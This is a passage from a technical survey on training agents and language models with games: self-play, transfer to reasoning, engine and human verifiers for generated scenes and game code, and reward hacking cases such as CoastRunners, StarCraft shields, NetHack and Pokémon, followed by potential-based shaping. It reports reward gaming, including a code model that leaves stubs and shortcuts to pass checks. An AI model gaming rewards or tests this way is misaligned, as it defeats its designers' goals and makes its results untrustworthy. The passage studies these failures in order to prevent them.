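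The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Sokoban and Tetris and reported gains of 2–56% across versions of these games. It also reported gains of 3–7% on Blocksworld, a block-stacking planning task, and about 6% on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, although the WebShop gain was unstable. These results are preliminary, and the post omits the starting scores and the variation between runs.

In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 100 game tasks at once. The model sees each game as a grid of text symbols, and returns run from −1 to 1. After 100 updates, its average return on new seeds rose from 0.012 to 0.319. All the text the model writes in an episode gets the same advantage, so training discourages a good move in a losing game as much as the blunder that lost it.

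### Self-play

A model that plays against an opponent needs one of suitable strength. Liu and colleagues have the model play itself, so its opponent improves as it does. They use tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker played with a three-card deck. All three games are zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. The winner gets 1, the loser gets −1, and a draw gives both 0.

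Self-play creates a problem when one side has an advantage. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe wins more often, so naive training would reinforce whatever first players happen to do. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate running average $b_{G,p}$ of the rewards for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtract it from the reward $R_p$:

$$A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

If the first player averages 0.3 and the second averages −0.3, a win has an advantage of 0.7 for the first player and 1.3 for the second.

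Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until they output little more than a move such as "bet". Their scores on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. The reward depended only on who won, not directly on the reasoning that the researchers cared about.

They trained five models with the correction and tested them on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics. As a control, they trained the same models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores as percentages.

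| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Liu and colleagues also replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Training against random moves collapsed, and training against either of two commercial models helped at first but then levelled off. They argue that fixed opponents let the model exploit a static strategy. They cite its win rate against one of them, Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, which rose from 0% to 62.5%, while a self-playing model kept winning about half its games against a recent version of itself. But real improvement would also raise the win rate against a fixed opponent. The smaller gains on reasoning benchmarks from fixed-opponent training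 are better evidence for self-play.

Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, think that rewarding wins alone is a mistake if the aim is general reasoning. A player can win at poker by remembering that a king beats a queen, or by listing the cases and computing expected values, and only the second habit is any use in mathematics. They change the advantage to

$$A = A_{\text{game}} \cdot \varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

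where GPT-4 scores how abstract the reasoning is ($\varphi$, from 0 to 1) and whether it develops over the game ($\psi$, from −1 to 1). A win through game-specific tricks then counts for little, but so does a loss through them. The change also gives up some of the appeal of game rewards, since a model could learn to write reasoning that merely sounds abstract to GPT-4.

Other successors use different games. According to *One Model, All Roles* (2026), MARSHAL uses tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that MARSHAL's developers report gains on reasoning tasks that involve several agents. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (2026) describes Vision-Zero, which applies self-play to images through the party game "Who is the Spy".

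### Better play and better reasoning

Training a model on games can improve it at those games, at unseen games, or at tasks outside games, but a gain in one does not guarantee a gain in the others. The table shows what the main studies measured. Where a study trained several models, the figures are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B or Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Study | Training games | Unseen games | Outside games |
|---|---|---|---|
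| Tong and colleagues | Correct answers: 25.8% → 32.1% | Correct answers: 27.1% → 30.5% | Seven benchmarks: 50.0% → 52.7% |
| Google | Gains of 2–56% | Not reported | Blocksworld +3–7%, WebShop about +6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Games won: 18.2% → 47.1% | Games won: 19.2% → 71.8% | Eight benchmarks: 34.0% → 44.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | Won 9 of 10 Snake games against the untrained model | Total Atari score: 1,253 → 2,251 | Visual mathematics: 47.7% → 50.6% |
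| Creus Castanyer and colleagues | Average return: 0.012 → 0.319 | Not reported | Reasoning Gym: 56.0% → 63.5% |

Even on the games used in training, a language model can play better without reasoning better. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) compared models that were shown either single best moves or whole sequences of good moves before reinforcement learning on chess. Both approaches led to comparably strong play, but the models shown single moves ended up with unfaithful reasoning, meaning that their explanations did not reflect how they chose their moves. Scoring only the moves with a chess engine would not reveal this difference.

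Answering questions about a game is also different from playing it. Tong and colleagues tested their Qwen model on ING-VP, a set of six interactive games, and it scored zero before and after training. In an easier version, the share of games it completed rose from 12% to 24%. Most of that gain came from Maze and the Tower of Hanoi. In Sokoban, which was one of the training games, completion rose only from 13% to 15%.

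The gains on unseen games in the table are uneven. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of the 998 extra Atari points that Xie and colleagues report. Their model did no better at Pong, and its score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

Liu and colleagues' untrained model won less often than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, and it won only 0.2% of games of Pig Dice, which is largely luck, so it was probably failing to produce usable moves. The instruction-tuned version of the model, which the researchers had not trained on games, won 57.6% of the time across all six games, close to the 59.5% of the model trained by self-play. Much of the apparent gain in skill may therefore be the ability to follow instructions.

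### Other explanations for the gains

The same doubt applies to the reasoning benchmarks, where a correct answer in the wrong format can score zero. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), which trained models on mathematics rather than games, shows how large this effect can be. Its base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer format, and supervised training raised this to 55%. On GSM8K, where the base model already used the right format, its score went from 83% to 82% after supervised training and to 88% after reinforcement learning, the only one of these gains that looks like better reasoning.

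Learning the answer format would explain why self-play added 8 to 10.5 points to Liu and colleagues' three base models but only 2.0 and 1.4 points to the two models that already had further training. It probably does not explain the whole gain, because imitating expert games should also teach a model the format, yet self-play beat imitation by 4.8 points on Qwen3-4B-Base.

Xie and colleagues ran a more direct control. They trained a model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It averaged 49.4% on outside benchmarks, compared with 49.1% for the untrained model and 62.3% for the model trained on real labels. If the gain from real labels came only from practice at writing answers, random labels should have produced much of it too. Supervised training on the same game data lowered the average to 47.2%.

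Most of the Snake model's gain was on questions about counting and arithmetic in scenes of 3D blocks, where its score rose from 54.9% to 82.6%. On visual mathematics it gained only 1.7 points. The Snake prompts also included advice on how to reason, such as finding the nearest apple by calculating distances. Without this advice, the gain in mathematics was 0.3 points, so the advice may have contributed more to that gain than the game did.

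It is also possible that almost any reinforcement learning would have helped. *When Domains Interact* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base, one of the models that Liu and colleagues used, on each of four subjects separately, and all four raised its score on MATH-500. Its skill at logic and puzzles, by contrast, improved mainly when it trained on them. A higher mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that training on games had any special benefit for this model.

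Some of the gains have also been hard to reproduce. Liu and colleagues reported that self-play raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 42.4% to 61.6% on AMC-23, a set of competition problems. When Feng and colleagues ran the same code, the trained model scored 45%, below the 50% they measured for the base model. Their own method reached 60%. AMC-23 has only 40 problems, so the drop from 50% to 45% is a difference of two problems. Feng and colleagues' headline result, a doubling from 10% to 20% on the 2024 AIME competition, is likewise an increase from three correct answers to six out of 30.

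Creus Castanyer and colleagues made the most useful comparison, because they trained the same model on games, mathematics or code and tested each version on 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of short reasoning tasks. The games version scored 63.48%, the mathematics version 62.29% and the code version 58.98%. They conclude that training on games can transfer better than training on mathematics or code. The lead over mathematics is not robust, because it comes from one training run of each kind and the mathematics version was ahead when answers had to be shorter. The mathematics version also trained repeatedly on the same 100 problems, while the games kept generating new situations. That variety is a practical advantage of games, but it does not show that playing them teaches reasoning better than mathematics does.

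Part of the 7.4-point accuracy gain over the untrained model may come from learning to give shorter answers that finish within the length limit. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 22.6% before training to 6.5% after training on games. This drop of 16 points is more than twice the gain in accuracy.

On harder tests from outside the collection, the games version showed no clear improvement. Its accuracy on recent mathematics competitions went from 78.55% to 78.42%. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs, it fell from 9.6% to 7.2%, and on a second set of software problems it rose from 8.0% to 8.9%. Neither software change was statistically significant.

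Puzzles provide better evidence that skills can transfer to mathematics. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) gave a model with 7 billion parameters additional training only on puzzles that require satisfying a set of constraints. An earlier project, Enigmata, had mixed mathematics problems into its puzzle training, which made the source of its gains unclear. After the puzzle-only training, the share of problems on the difficult OlymMATH-Hard test that the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The gain is less likely to come from learning the answer format, because a single well-formatted success in 32 attempts is enough for a problem to count as solved. But this measure doesn't show how reliably the model solves the problems, and the training combined worked examples with rewards, so the gain can't be attributed to the rewards alone.

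## Rewarding agents that build scenes and games

An engine can score agents that build games as well as agents that play finished ones. The agent outputs a furnished room, a level or a program of rules, and the engine loads it, runs it and reports faults. In Sokoban, the designers fixed the rules, so the verifier only had to check the moves. An agent that builds a game may also write the rules, which means far more can go wrong.

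### What an engine can check in a built scene

Zhou and colleagues list the properties that an engine can test with little compute. For each test, the last column of the table adds an example of a fault that the test would miss.

| Property | How the engine tests it | A fault it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Loading | Opens the scene and its files | The room contains the wrong furniture |
| Collisions | Looks for overlaps between colliders, the simplified shapes that stand in for objects | A chair faces the wall |
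| Stable physics | Runs the simulation and watches for objects that fall or drift | The books are in a neat pile on the floor |
| Reachable areas | Computes a navmesh, a map of the surfaces a character can walk on, and looks for a route | The route is too dark for a player to notice |
| Scripts | Runs them and watches for errors and for states where the player is stuck | A switch works but controls the wrong lamp |
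| Reaching the goal | Sends a test character towards it from a fixed seed | The level is tedious |

Zhou and colleagues leave human reviewers to judge whether the scene fits the brief, is visually legible, and suits the production.

Designers can check some of this with code. If the brief asks for four chairs, a program can count them. *MetaSpatial* (2025), which trains a model to lay out rooms, rewards the right number of objects and penalizes collisions. It also sends a picture of the room to GPT-4o, which rates qualities its rules can't measure, such as realism, colour and atmosphere. These ratings cover more of the task but bring back the blind spots of learned judges.

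### Combining human acceptance with engine checks

Zhou and colleagues base their method on an analogy with programming. A compiler and a test suite catch many of a program's errors with little effort, but a developer may still reject code that passes every test because it is hard to maintain or doesn't solve the intended problem. They treat a game scene as a program, the engine as its compiler and automated playtests as its test suite, and leave the final decision to a developer. They call training on both the automated checks and the developer's judgment reinforcement learning with human-engine verification (RLHEV).

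The aim is to find the output $y$ that solves

$$\max_{y}\; \Big[\,A(y) - \sum_{i} w_i\,p_i(y)\Big] \quad \text{with every hard condition } g_j(y) = 1$$

Here $A$ is the reviewer's score for the output, given the brief, and is typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Each $p_i$ is a penalty based on an engine measurement, such as how deeply two objects overlap. It is zero when the measurement shows no problem, and its weight $w_i$ can depend on the context of the review. Each $g_j$ is a hard condition, such as whether the scene loads, and human approval cannot make up for failing one.

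For training, they use a simpler reward:

$$r = \mathbb{I}\{\text{all hard conditions pass}\}\,(0.65\,h + 0.35\,e)$$

In this formula, $h$ is the human score and $e$ is the engine's score, both between 0 and 1. The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if every hard condition passes and 0 otherwise.

One example is a storage room. The brief is for a playable room with a clear path to the exit. In the first version, a crate labelled crate_07 fails the collision check, and the reviewer asks for a revision. The agent moves the crate and regenerates its collider. The room now passes the navmesh check, and the reviewer accepts it.

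If the collision check is a hard condition, the first version earns 0, however good it looks. If the engine scores the repaired room at 0.9 and the reviewer accepts it, the room earns 0.65 + 0.315 = 0.965. If the reviewer still rejected it, perhaps because it looked like a corridor with one box in it, it would earn 0.315.

These weights ensure that an accepted scene, which earns at least 0.65, always scores higher than a rejected one, which earns at most 0.35. But a rejected scene can still earn some reward, so rejection is not quite the veto that Zhou and colleagues describe. If a model produces only rejected scenes, the tidiest will earn the most.

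They expect the checks to become more demanding as models improve, and describe four levels. The first is validity, meaning the scene loads. The second is physical plausibility, so the crates stay where the agent put them. The third is functional correctness, which requires a usable path to the exit. The fourth is playability, meaning agents and people can complete the game as intended. The first three checks can be automatic, but the last involves human players.

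### Results on UnitySceneBench

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on UnitySceneBench, a benchmark they built from edits to assets in the Unity engine. Each edit comes with engine checks and a reviewer's verdict. They used 720 edits for training, 80 for validation and 200 for testing. Reviewers had accepted half of the test edits.

In the generation task, a model creates Unity assets and receives a quality score. With all 720 training examples, models trained on human and engine rewards averaged 0.8197 over eight seeds, compared with 0.7934 for engine rewards alone. The lead is small, but it also appeared with 320 examples, where the combined reward gave 0.7936, engine rewards alone gave 0.7550 and human rewards alone gave 0.7515. Rewards from CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, gave 0.7316. Adding human rewards to engine rewards therefore raised the score about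 as much as increasing the training data from 320 to 720 examples.

In the classification task, a model predicts whether the reviewer accepted an edit. The combined reward's primary score, a weighted mix of four measures, was 0.681, which was 0.098 above the next-best method. Its accuracy was 66.5%, a lead of 12 points.

These classification figures are inflated because they show each method's best test-set result from eight runs. The combined method clearly beat random guessing, which would reach a best accuracy of about 55% over eight runs on 200 balanced examples. The next-best method scored 54.5%, so it may not have beaten guessing. This is odd because some of the other methods were trained directly on reviewers' verdicts. It would be worth repeating the comparison on a larger test set.

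The combined model was probably also lenient. If its F1 score of 0.733 treats acceptance as the positive class, the model approved about 92 of the 100 accepted edits and about 59 of the 100 rejected ones, so an agent trained on its approvals would be rewarded for most bad edits.

Training on Unity first also improved scores on other engines. A model trained on Unity and then on Unreal scored 0.35 on Unreal, compared with 0.25 for a model trained only on Unreal. On Godot, the same approach raised the score from 0.15 to 0.35. On a separate set of unfamiliar Unity examples, similar earlier training raised the score from 0.25 to 0.75.

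A language model assigned these scores using the same rubric as the human reviewers. Zhou and colleagues criticize learned judges as a source of reward, but they used this one only for evaluation, and people checked every score. They argue that no engine measurement is comparable across Unity, Unreal and Godot. The original model scored 0.25 on both new engines without any of this training, so the full procedure added only 0.10. The "engine accuracy" they also report stayed below 1% in every condition, so the evidence for transfer comes mostly from the judge's scores.

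The experiments also did little to test whether agents could exploit the checks. The Unity models trained on stored candidates that already had rewards, so they could not search for a weakness in the verifier by trying new scenes. In their appendix on limitations, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could get around a loose collision or navigation check if designers relied on it alone. They propose several verifiers, randomized and held-out checks, and human review. They also say the classification result does not establish the quality of a finished game.

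### Bland scenes

On the paper's discussion page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and papers, a commenter objected that "crash-free is a low bar". The commenter wrote that a game can run without being coherent past the first level, and that a reward for not crashing would favour bland, safe scenes. They wanted to see the results hold up when people played them. Zhou and colleagues agreed that running without a crash is far from sufficient, and replied that their method combines engine checks with human acceptance and feedback from playthroughs. This describes the method fairly, but the experiments used verdicts on edited assets. Zhou and colleagues list playable games and studies with human players as next steps.

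The commenter's worry is reasonable, because an empty room has no collisions and no blocked exit. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *PhyScene3D*, where they trained a model to arrange objects on tables. When they used GRPO to reward only the absence of collisions, the model produced fewer collisions, but its layouts became sparse and simplistic and stopped following the instructions. The average rating from a GPT judge fell from 8.96 to 8.47.

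To fix this, they take a layout from an earlier version of the model and use a physics program to push overlapping objects apart, while preserving relations such as a pen standing in its holder. The model then trains on the collision reward and on imitating the corrected layout. This brought the rating back to 8.93. Collisions remained in 41.6% of scenes, compared with 81.5% of the human-annotated reference scenes.

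In *iARCS*, Adhikari, Neupane and colleagues (2026) instead revise the reward during training. They first train a scene generator to avoid collisions and keep furniture inside the room. A language model then turns a request, such as a narrow bedroom with a 0.2-metre walking path, into Python code that scores each scene. After every ten rounds of training, the language model reviews the reward statistics, partly to prevent reward hacking, and rewrites the code if progress has stalled or the logic looks wrong.

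Moya and colleagues' theorem implies that the reward statistics alone could not reveal such hacking. But the language model also receives overhead pictures of the scenes, which could show that a walking path was clear because the wardrobe had been removed. Adhikari and colleagues report that adding their generated scenes to another generator's training data improved walkability and reduced collisions, with no loss on a standard measure of realism and diversity.

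### Rewards for generated game code

An agent that writes a game's rules needs different checks from one that arranges furniture. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small 3-billion-parameter model, to turn written rules into Python programs. Each program has to list the legal moves, carry them out, assign the final rewards and determine what each player can see.

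Their verifier gives each program a score from 0 to 1 in each of four tiers and adds them up with these weights:

1. **Structure (0.15).** The code compiles and contains the required functions.
2. **Random play (0.25).** The verifier plays 100 random games. The program must not crash, the same move from the same state must always have the same result, and legal moves must exist until the game ends and not afterwards.
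3. **Rules (0.30).** The program must reproduce about five short scenarios, such as a win or an illegal move, which a stronger language model wrote from the rules.
4. **Hidden information (0.30).** In games such as poker, the program must invent a possible history of the game that matches what one player has seen.

The second tier counts only if a program passes the first, and the last two count only if it scores at least 0.5 on the second. The weights limit how much a program can score just for running without crashing. A "chess" program that declares the game over after one move could pass every test in the first two tiers, but those tiers are worth only 0.40 together.

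Serapio and colleagues trained on 23 games and tested on seven others, generating 25 programs for each. The table gives average scores as percentages.

| Model | Structure | Random play | Rules | Hidden information | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3B model | 77.5 | 70.2 | 8.5 | 3.3 | 47.3 |
| Trained on example programs | 78.0 | 74.3 | 9.4 | 2.0 | 49.0 |
| Trained on rewards | 83.3 | 75.3 | 8.4 | 3.7 | 50.4 |
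| Trained on examples, then rewards | 86.3 | 75.1 | 14.4 | 5.3 | 53.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.4 | 84.6 | 33.8 | 14.0 | 66.7 |

Training on rewards alone made the programs better formed but no more faithful to the rules. Training on examples and then on rewards improved the rules score, but two games, Generalized Chess and the board game Y, account for about nine-tenths of that gain. On three of the other five games, the score stayed the same or fell slightly.

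The model also avoided the hardest function, which invents a history. It often left a stub that returned an empty list, so the researchers added a penalty for stubs. The trained model still took shortcuts that the penalty did not catch, such as returning only the last move, and sometimes commented that the full logic was too difficult.

In *OpenGame*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar idea to a larger model, GameCoder-27B, which writes browser games. They rewarded it for passing unit tests on single components, such as collision detection, and tested it on whole games. This stage of training raised the score for building and running properly from 63.5 to 63.9, the visual score from 55.7 to 57.0, and the score for matching the request from 52.5 to 54.1. These gains are small, perhaps because many failures arise when components that work on their own are combined.

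Performance also varies with the kind of game. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the underlying model, the same system scored 76.8 for matching the request on platform games but 52.6 on puzzle games. A broken jump in a platform game is easy to see. Jiang and colleagues explain that logic errors in puzzle and strategy games often cause no crash or warning, so the agent gets no sign that a repair is needed.

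### Testing whether a generated game is playable

An agent that plays a game to find silent errors may never reach the part that is broken. *GameGen-Verifier* (Jia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by starting each test in the middle of the game. A language model divides the game's description into keypoints, each with a starting condition, a short series of actions and an expected result. To test a boss fight, for example, the verifier reads the game's code, places the player and the boss in the arena and sets their health directly. It then carries out a few actions and checks the result with code where possible, and otherwise with a model that looks at screenshots.

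They tested the method on 100 generated browser games and compared its verdicts on each part of the description with those of three human players. With OpenAI's Codex as the underlying agent, the method agreed with the majority of the players 92.2% of the time and took about seven minutes. An agent that had to play the games and check every requirement agreed 58.8% of the time and took about two hours, mostly because it failed to confirm features that worked.

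The errors would matter if designers used the verifier as a reward. It passed every feature that the human players had passed, so its only mistakes were approving faulty features. Accuracy and precision figures imply that it approved about 40% of the faulty features, while the slower agent approved about 7%. A model trained on the faster verifier would earn reward for many faulty features, and could learn to produce more of the kinds that the verifier misses.

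A test that starts in the middle of a game also doesn't check whether a player can get there. The boss fight may work even if the door leading to it never opens, so the door needs its own keypoint. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their list of keypoints may be incomplete, and that a pass means only that no test found a violation. The method also needs access to the game's code, and they have not yet tested it on Unity, Unreal or Godot.

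*OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses hand-written tests to evaluate agents that edit games in Roblox Studio. Some tests inspect the edited scene, while others start the game and send simulated player input. In one task, the agent has to fix an error about a missing function that should list the drivers in a race. The function has to return the drivers, so code that only stops the error message fails. The best of 13 models, Claude Fable 5, solved 51.7% of the 84 main tasks on a single attempt.

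The researchers also ran the tests on unedited games. Even after they removed some faulty tasks, the unedited games passed 5 of the remaining 113. They kept these 5 to test whether an agent preserves features that already work, but using them for training would reward an agent for changing nothing. The simulated players follow fixed scripts, which makes the results repeatable, though Turkel and colleagues say real players behave very differently.

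## Scores that can be earned without reaching the goal

A reward can be wrong even when the engine has no bugs. In the cases below, the games kept score and drew their screens as their developers intended, and the agents broke no rules. The agents still missed the goal because the reward was for something they could do without reaching it.

### CoastRunners

The best-known case dates from 2016 and involves CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that most people would play to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats. Players score by hitting targets along the route, and the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well an agent raced, and included the game in an internal benchmark.

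In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over the same three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet the agent scored on average 20% more than human players.

On a chart of scores, this would have looked like superhuman racing. Watching the boat or checking whether it ever finished would have revealed the problem. The post suggested that an agent could imitate human players, have people rate its episodes, or learn from many similar games that the goal of a race is usually to finish. It did not report trying any of these remedies on the game. Leike and colleagues later built Boat Race, a small gridworld based on the same problem.

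### When a loop is worth more than the goal

A designer can estimate in advance whether a loop will be worth more than the goal. Suppose that finishing a race pays 100 points fifty steps from now and ends the episode. With a discount rate of 0.99, finishing is worth

$$100 \times 0.99^{50} \approx 60.5$$

A loop that pays $c$ points every ten steps for ever is worth

$$c\,(0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{30} + \dots) = c\,\frac{0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99^{10}} \approx 9.46\,c$$

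The loop is therefore worth more than finishing if each lap gives more than 60.5 / 9.46 ≈ 6.4 points, which is less than a fifteenth of the reward for finishing. The table shows how this threshold changes when the designer alters only one feature of the game.

| Change to the game | Points per target at which looping beats finishing |
|---|---|
| None | 6.4 |
| The finish is 100 steps away | 3.9 |
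| A lap takes 5 steps | 3.1 |
| The target takes 30 steps to reappear | 17.4 |
| The target never reappears | 66.9 |
| The episode stops after 100 steps | 10.1 |

The position of the targets matters because a tight cluster makes for short laps. Respawning matters more, because an agent may detour to hit a target that never reappears but then has no reason to stay.

The figure for the shorter episode assumes that the agent either races or loops, but an agent that can see the clock may do both. If each lap earns 8 points and returns the boat to where it started, looping for fifty steps and then racing to the finish earns about 66.5 points, compared with 60.5 for racing at once and 48 for looping throughout. Checking that the boat finished would not catch this exploit, just as checking that the level was solved would not catch the Sokoban player who pushes a box on and off its target before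 finishing the puzzle.

Changing the discount rate $\gamma$ gives little protection against the endless loop. In the original layout, the threshold peaks at only 8.2 points, when $\gamma$ is about 0.978. A higher $\gamma$ makes the agent value the loop more, and a lower one makes it place almost no value on the distant finish, so the threshold is about 1 point at both 0.9 and 0.999.

### Enemy shields that grow back

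*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) sets up small battles in StarCraft II, a strategy game, with a separate agent controlling each unit on one side. The goal is to win as many battles as possible. Because a win comes only at the end, the default reward also gives points for damaging and killing enemy units, with a bonus for winning. However, an enemy's shield can reappear after it is damaged.

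Units of the Protoss, one of the game's races, have shields that absorb damage before their health drops and regrow if nobody attacks for a while. According to Dharna and colleagues, the reward counted damage to shields as well as to health. The agents learned to leave Protoss units alive when they could have killed them, wait for the shields to regrow and attack again. In the loop calculation, the shield is the target, and its regrowth time sets the length of a lap.

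The benchmark's main measure is the share of test battles won, which works as a hidden score. An agent can earn more reward by spending the battle wearing down the same shields, without winning more often. A battle that runs out of time counts as a defeat.

The designers patched the exploit. They also offer a simpler reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, which gives agents nothing for damaging shields. However, agents trained without reward shaping found a different exploit, which was to leave the area where they were supposed to fight. Punishing retreat would have been a bad fix, because in one scenario three units face five Protoss fighters that are strong against them, and the only way to win is to make the enemy give chase and kill them one by one.

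*StarCraft II* (2017) similarly offers two rewards for the full game. One is based on the result, and the paper calls it the reward that researchers really care about. The other is a score that updates more often, rising as the player mines resources and falling as the player loses units and buildings. This score is easier to learn from but only partly tracks winning.

### Staying on NetHack's early levels

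Researchers have used the NetHack score to rank agents as well as to train them. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked entries by the number of games won and then by median score. Nobody came close to winning a game, so the median score decided the result.

The organizers analysed the finalists' trajectories and found that some entries deliberately kept their characters on the top levels of the dungeon. Dharna and colleagues describe this as reward hacking, and say that many high-scoring agents learned to stay on early levels and kill monsters there instead of progressing towards a win.

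The top three entries were all hand-written bots without neural networks, so their programmers had chosen the strategy and the bots had not learned it. The winner, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then descended quickly, according to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024). Staying near the top may be sensible preparation for a dangerous dungeon, but Hambro and colleagues suspect that it also contributed to the large number of starved characters, because an agent that doesn't explore can easily run out of food.

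Ranking entries by their median score rewarded caution. Each entry had to play many kinds of character, and improving its best games did not raise the median. If a Valkyrie, one of the easier characters, scored 60,000 instead of 30,000, the median would stay the same, but keeping a weak Tourist alive longer could raise it. Some entries ended their games at a certain score to avoid using up the time allowed for evaluation.

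The contest-winning agent's median score was 5,300. One in twenty of its Valkyries scored more than 30,000, although a player can win the game with as little as 12,200. An agent can therefore score as much as some winning players without being close to winning. Human players average about 7 million in the games they win.

Agents trained on score sometimes get well below the surface. The monks that Küttler and colleagues trained this way in 2020 reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, and one reached level 11. Score and progress tend to rise together among weak players. When *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* gave 14 language models a library of ready-made skills, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster, their average score rose 3.8-fold and their average progress towards a win rose 2.9-fold. These models had not trained on score, so nothing had pushed them to raise their score without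 making progress. Researchers still use score as the reward but now also report progress, using the BALROG benchmark's measure.

### Watching flowers for novelty

A designer who doesn't trust the game's score can reward exploration instead. Pokémon Red is a long role-playing game in which an agent may take tens of thousands of actions before it achieves anything the game records, such as earning a badge. Dharna and colleagues include an account by a programmer named Whidden, whose first reward function for the game gave the agent credit for seeing something new.

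At every step, the wrapper compared the current screen with the shrunken copies of earlier screens it had stored. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the wrapper stored a copy of the current screen.

Rewarding new screens worked well at first, and the agent quickly learned to leave the room where the game begins. But it then stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that the animated water, animated flowers and walking characters there kept combining into screens that the wrapper counted as new. Three characters who can each stand on ten different squares, for example, produce up to a thousand arrangements, without counting the flowers' movement. Staying there earned reward much more easily than walking to the next town.

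Whidden fixed the problem by raising the threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to count as new. The agent then began to explore the rest of the map. The fix depends on new places changing the screen more than flowers do, and a threshold set too high would also ignore small discoveries, such as an item on the floor.

Researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem, after the idea of an agent that keeps watching a screen of unpredictable images. Dharna and colleagues point out that the flowers would not have distracted an agent that received only a list of the objects in view, though such an agent might find another endless source of novelty in the list.

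Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) report in *PokeRL* that Pokémon agents still often get stuck repeating actions, opening menus over and over or wandering aimlessly. They added several layers of protection against loops and menu spam, and a more detailed shaping reward. They set the agent the modest targets of leaving the house, reaching the tall grass outside the starting town and winning the first battle against a rival.

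### Shaping that a loop cannot exploit

Researchers had seen reward loops long before CoastRunners. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example in which an agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, repeating this forever earns more than any finite reward for reaching the goal.

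The solution is to charge for the move back. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a particular form of shaping is always safe. The designer assigns each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

In Klassen's example, with $\gamma = 1$, the potential rises by 3 with each step closer to the goal. An agent that steps forward and then back gains 3 extra points and then loses them, so the round trip lowers its score by 2 points, just as it did before the designer added shaping.

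The same cancellation happens on every route. Over three moves with $\gamma = 1$, the extra rewards add up to

$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. If the route is a loop, $s_3$ is the same state as $s_0$ and the total is zero. With discounting and $n$ moves, the sum becomes

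$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t\,[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)] = \gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains that the first term on the right vanishes if the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. The remaining term, $-\Phi(s_0)$, depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

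This holds even though a loop can earn positive shaping reward when rewards are discounted. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that loops earn none. Suppose a state has a potential of −10 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. An agent that stands still there earns −9.9 + 10 = 0.1 points at every step, for a discounted total of 10 points over an infinite future. An agent that steps straight to a goal with a potential of zero earns the same 10 points at once, so standing still gives no advantage.

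Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a partial converse. If the designer assumes nothing about the environment's behavior or the original reward, then apart from simple rescaling, no other form of extra reward based on single moves is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged. Part of the result is older, as the course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975.

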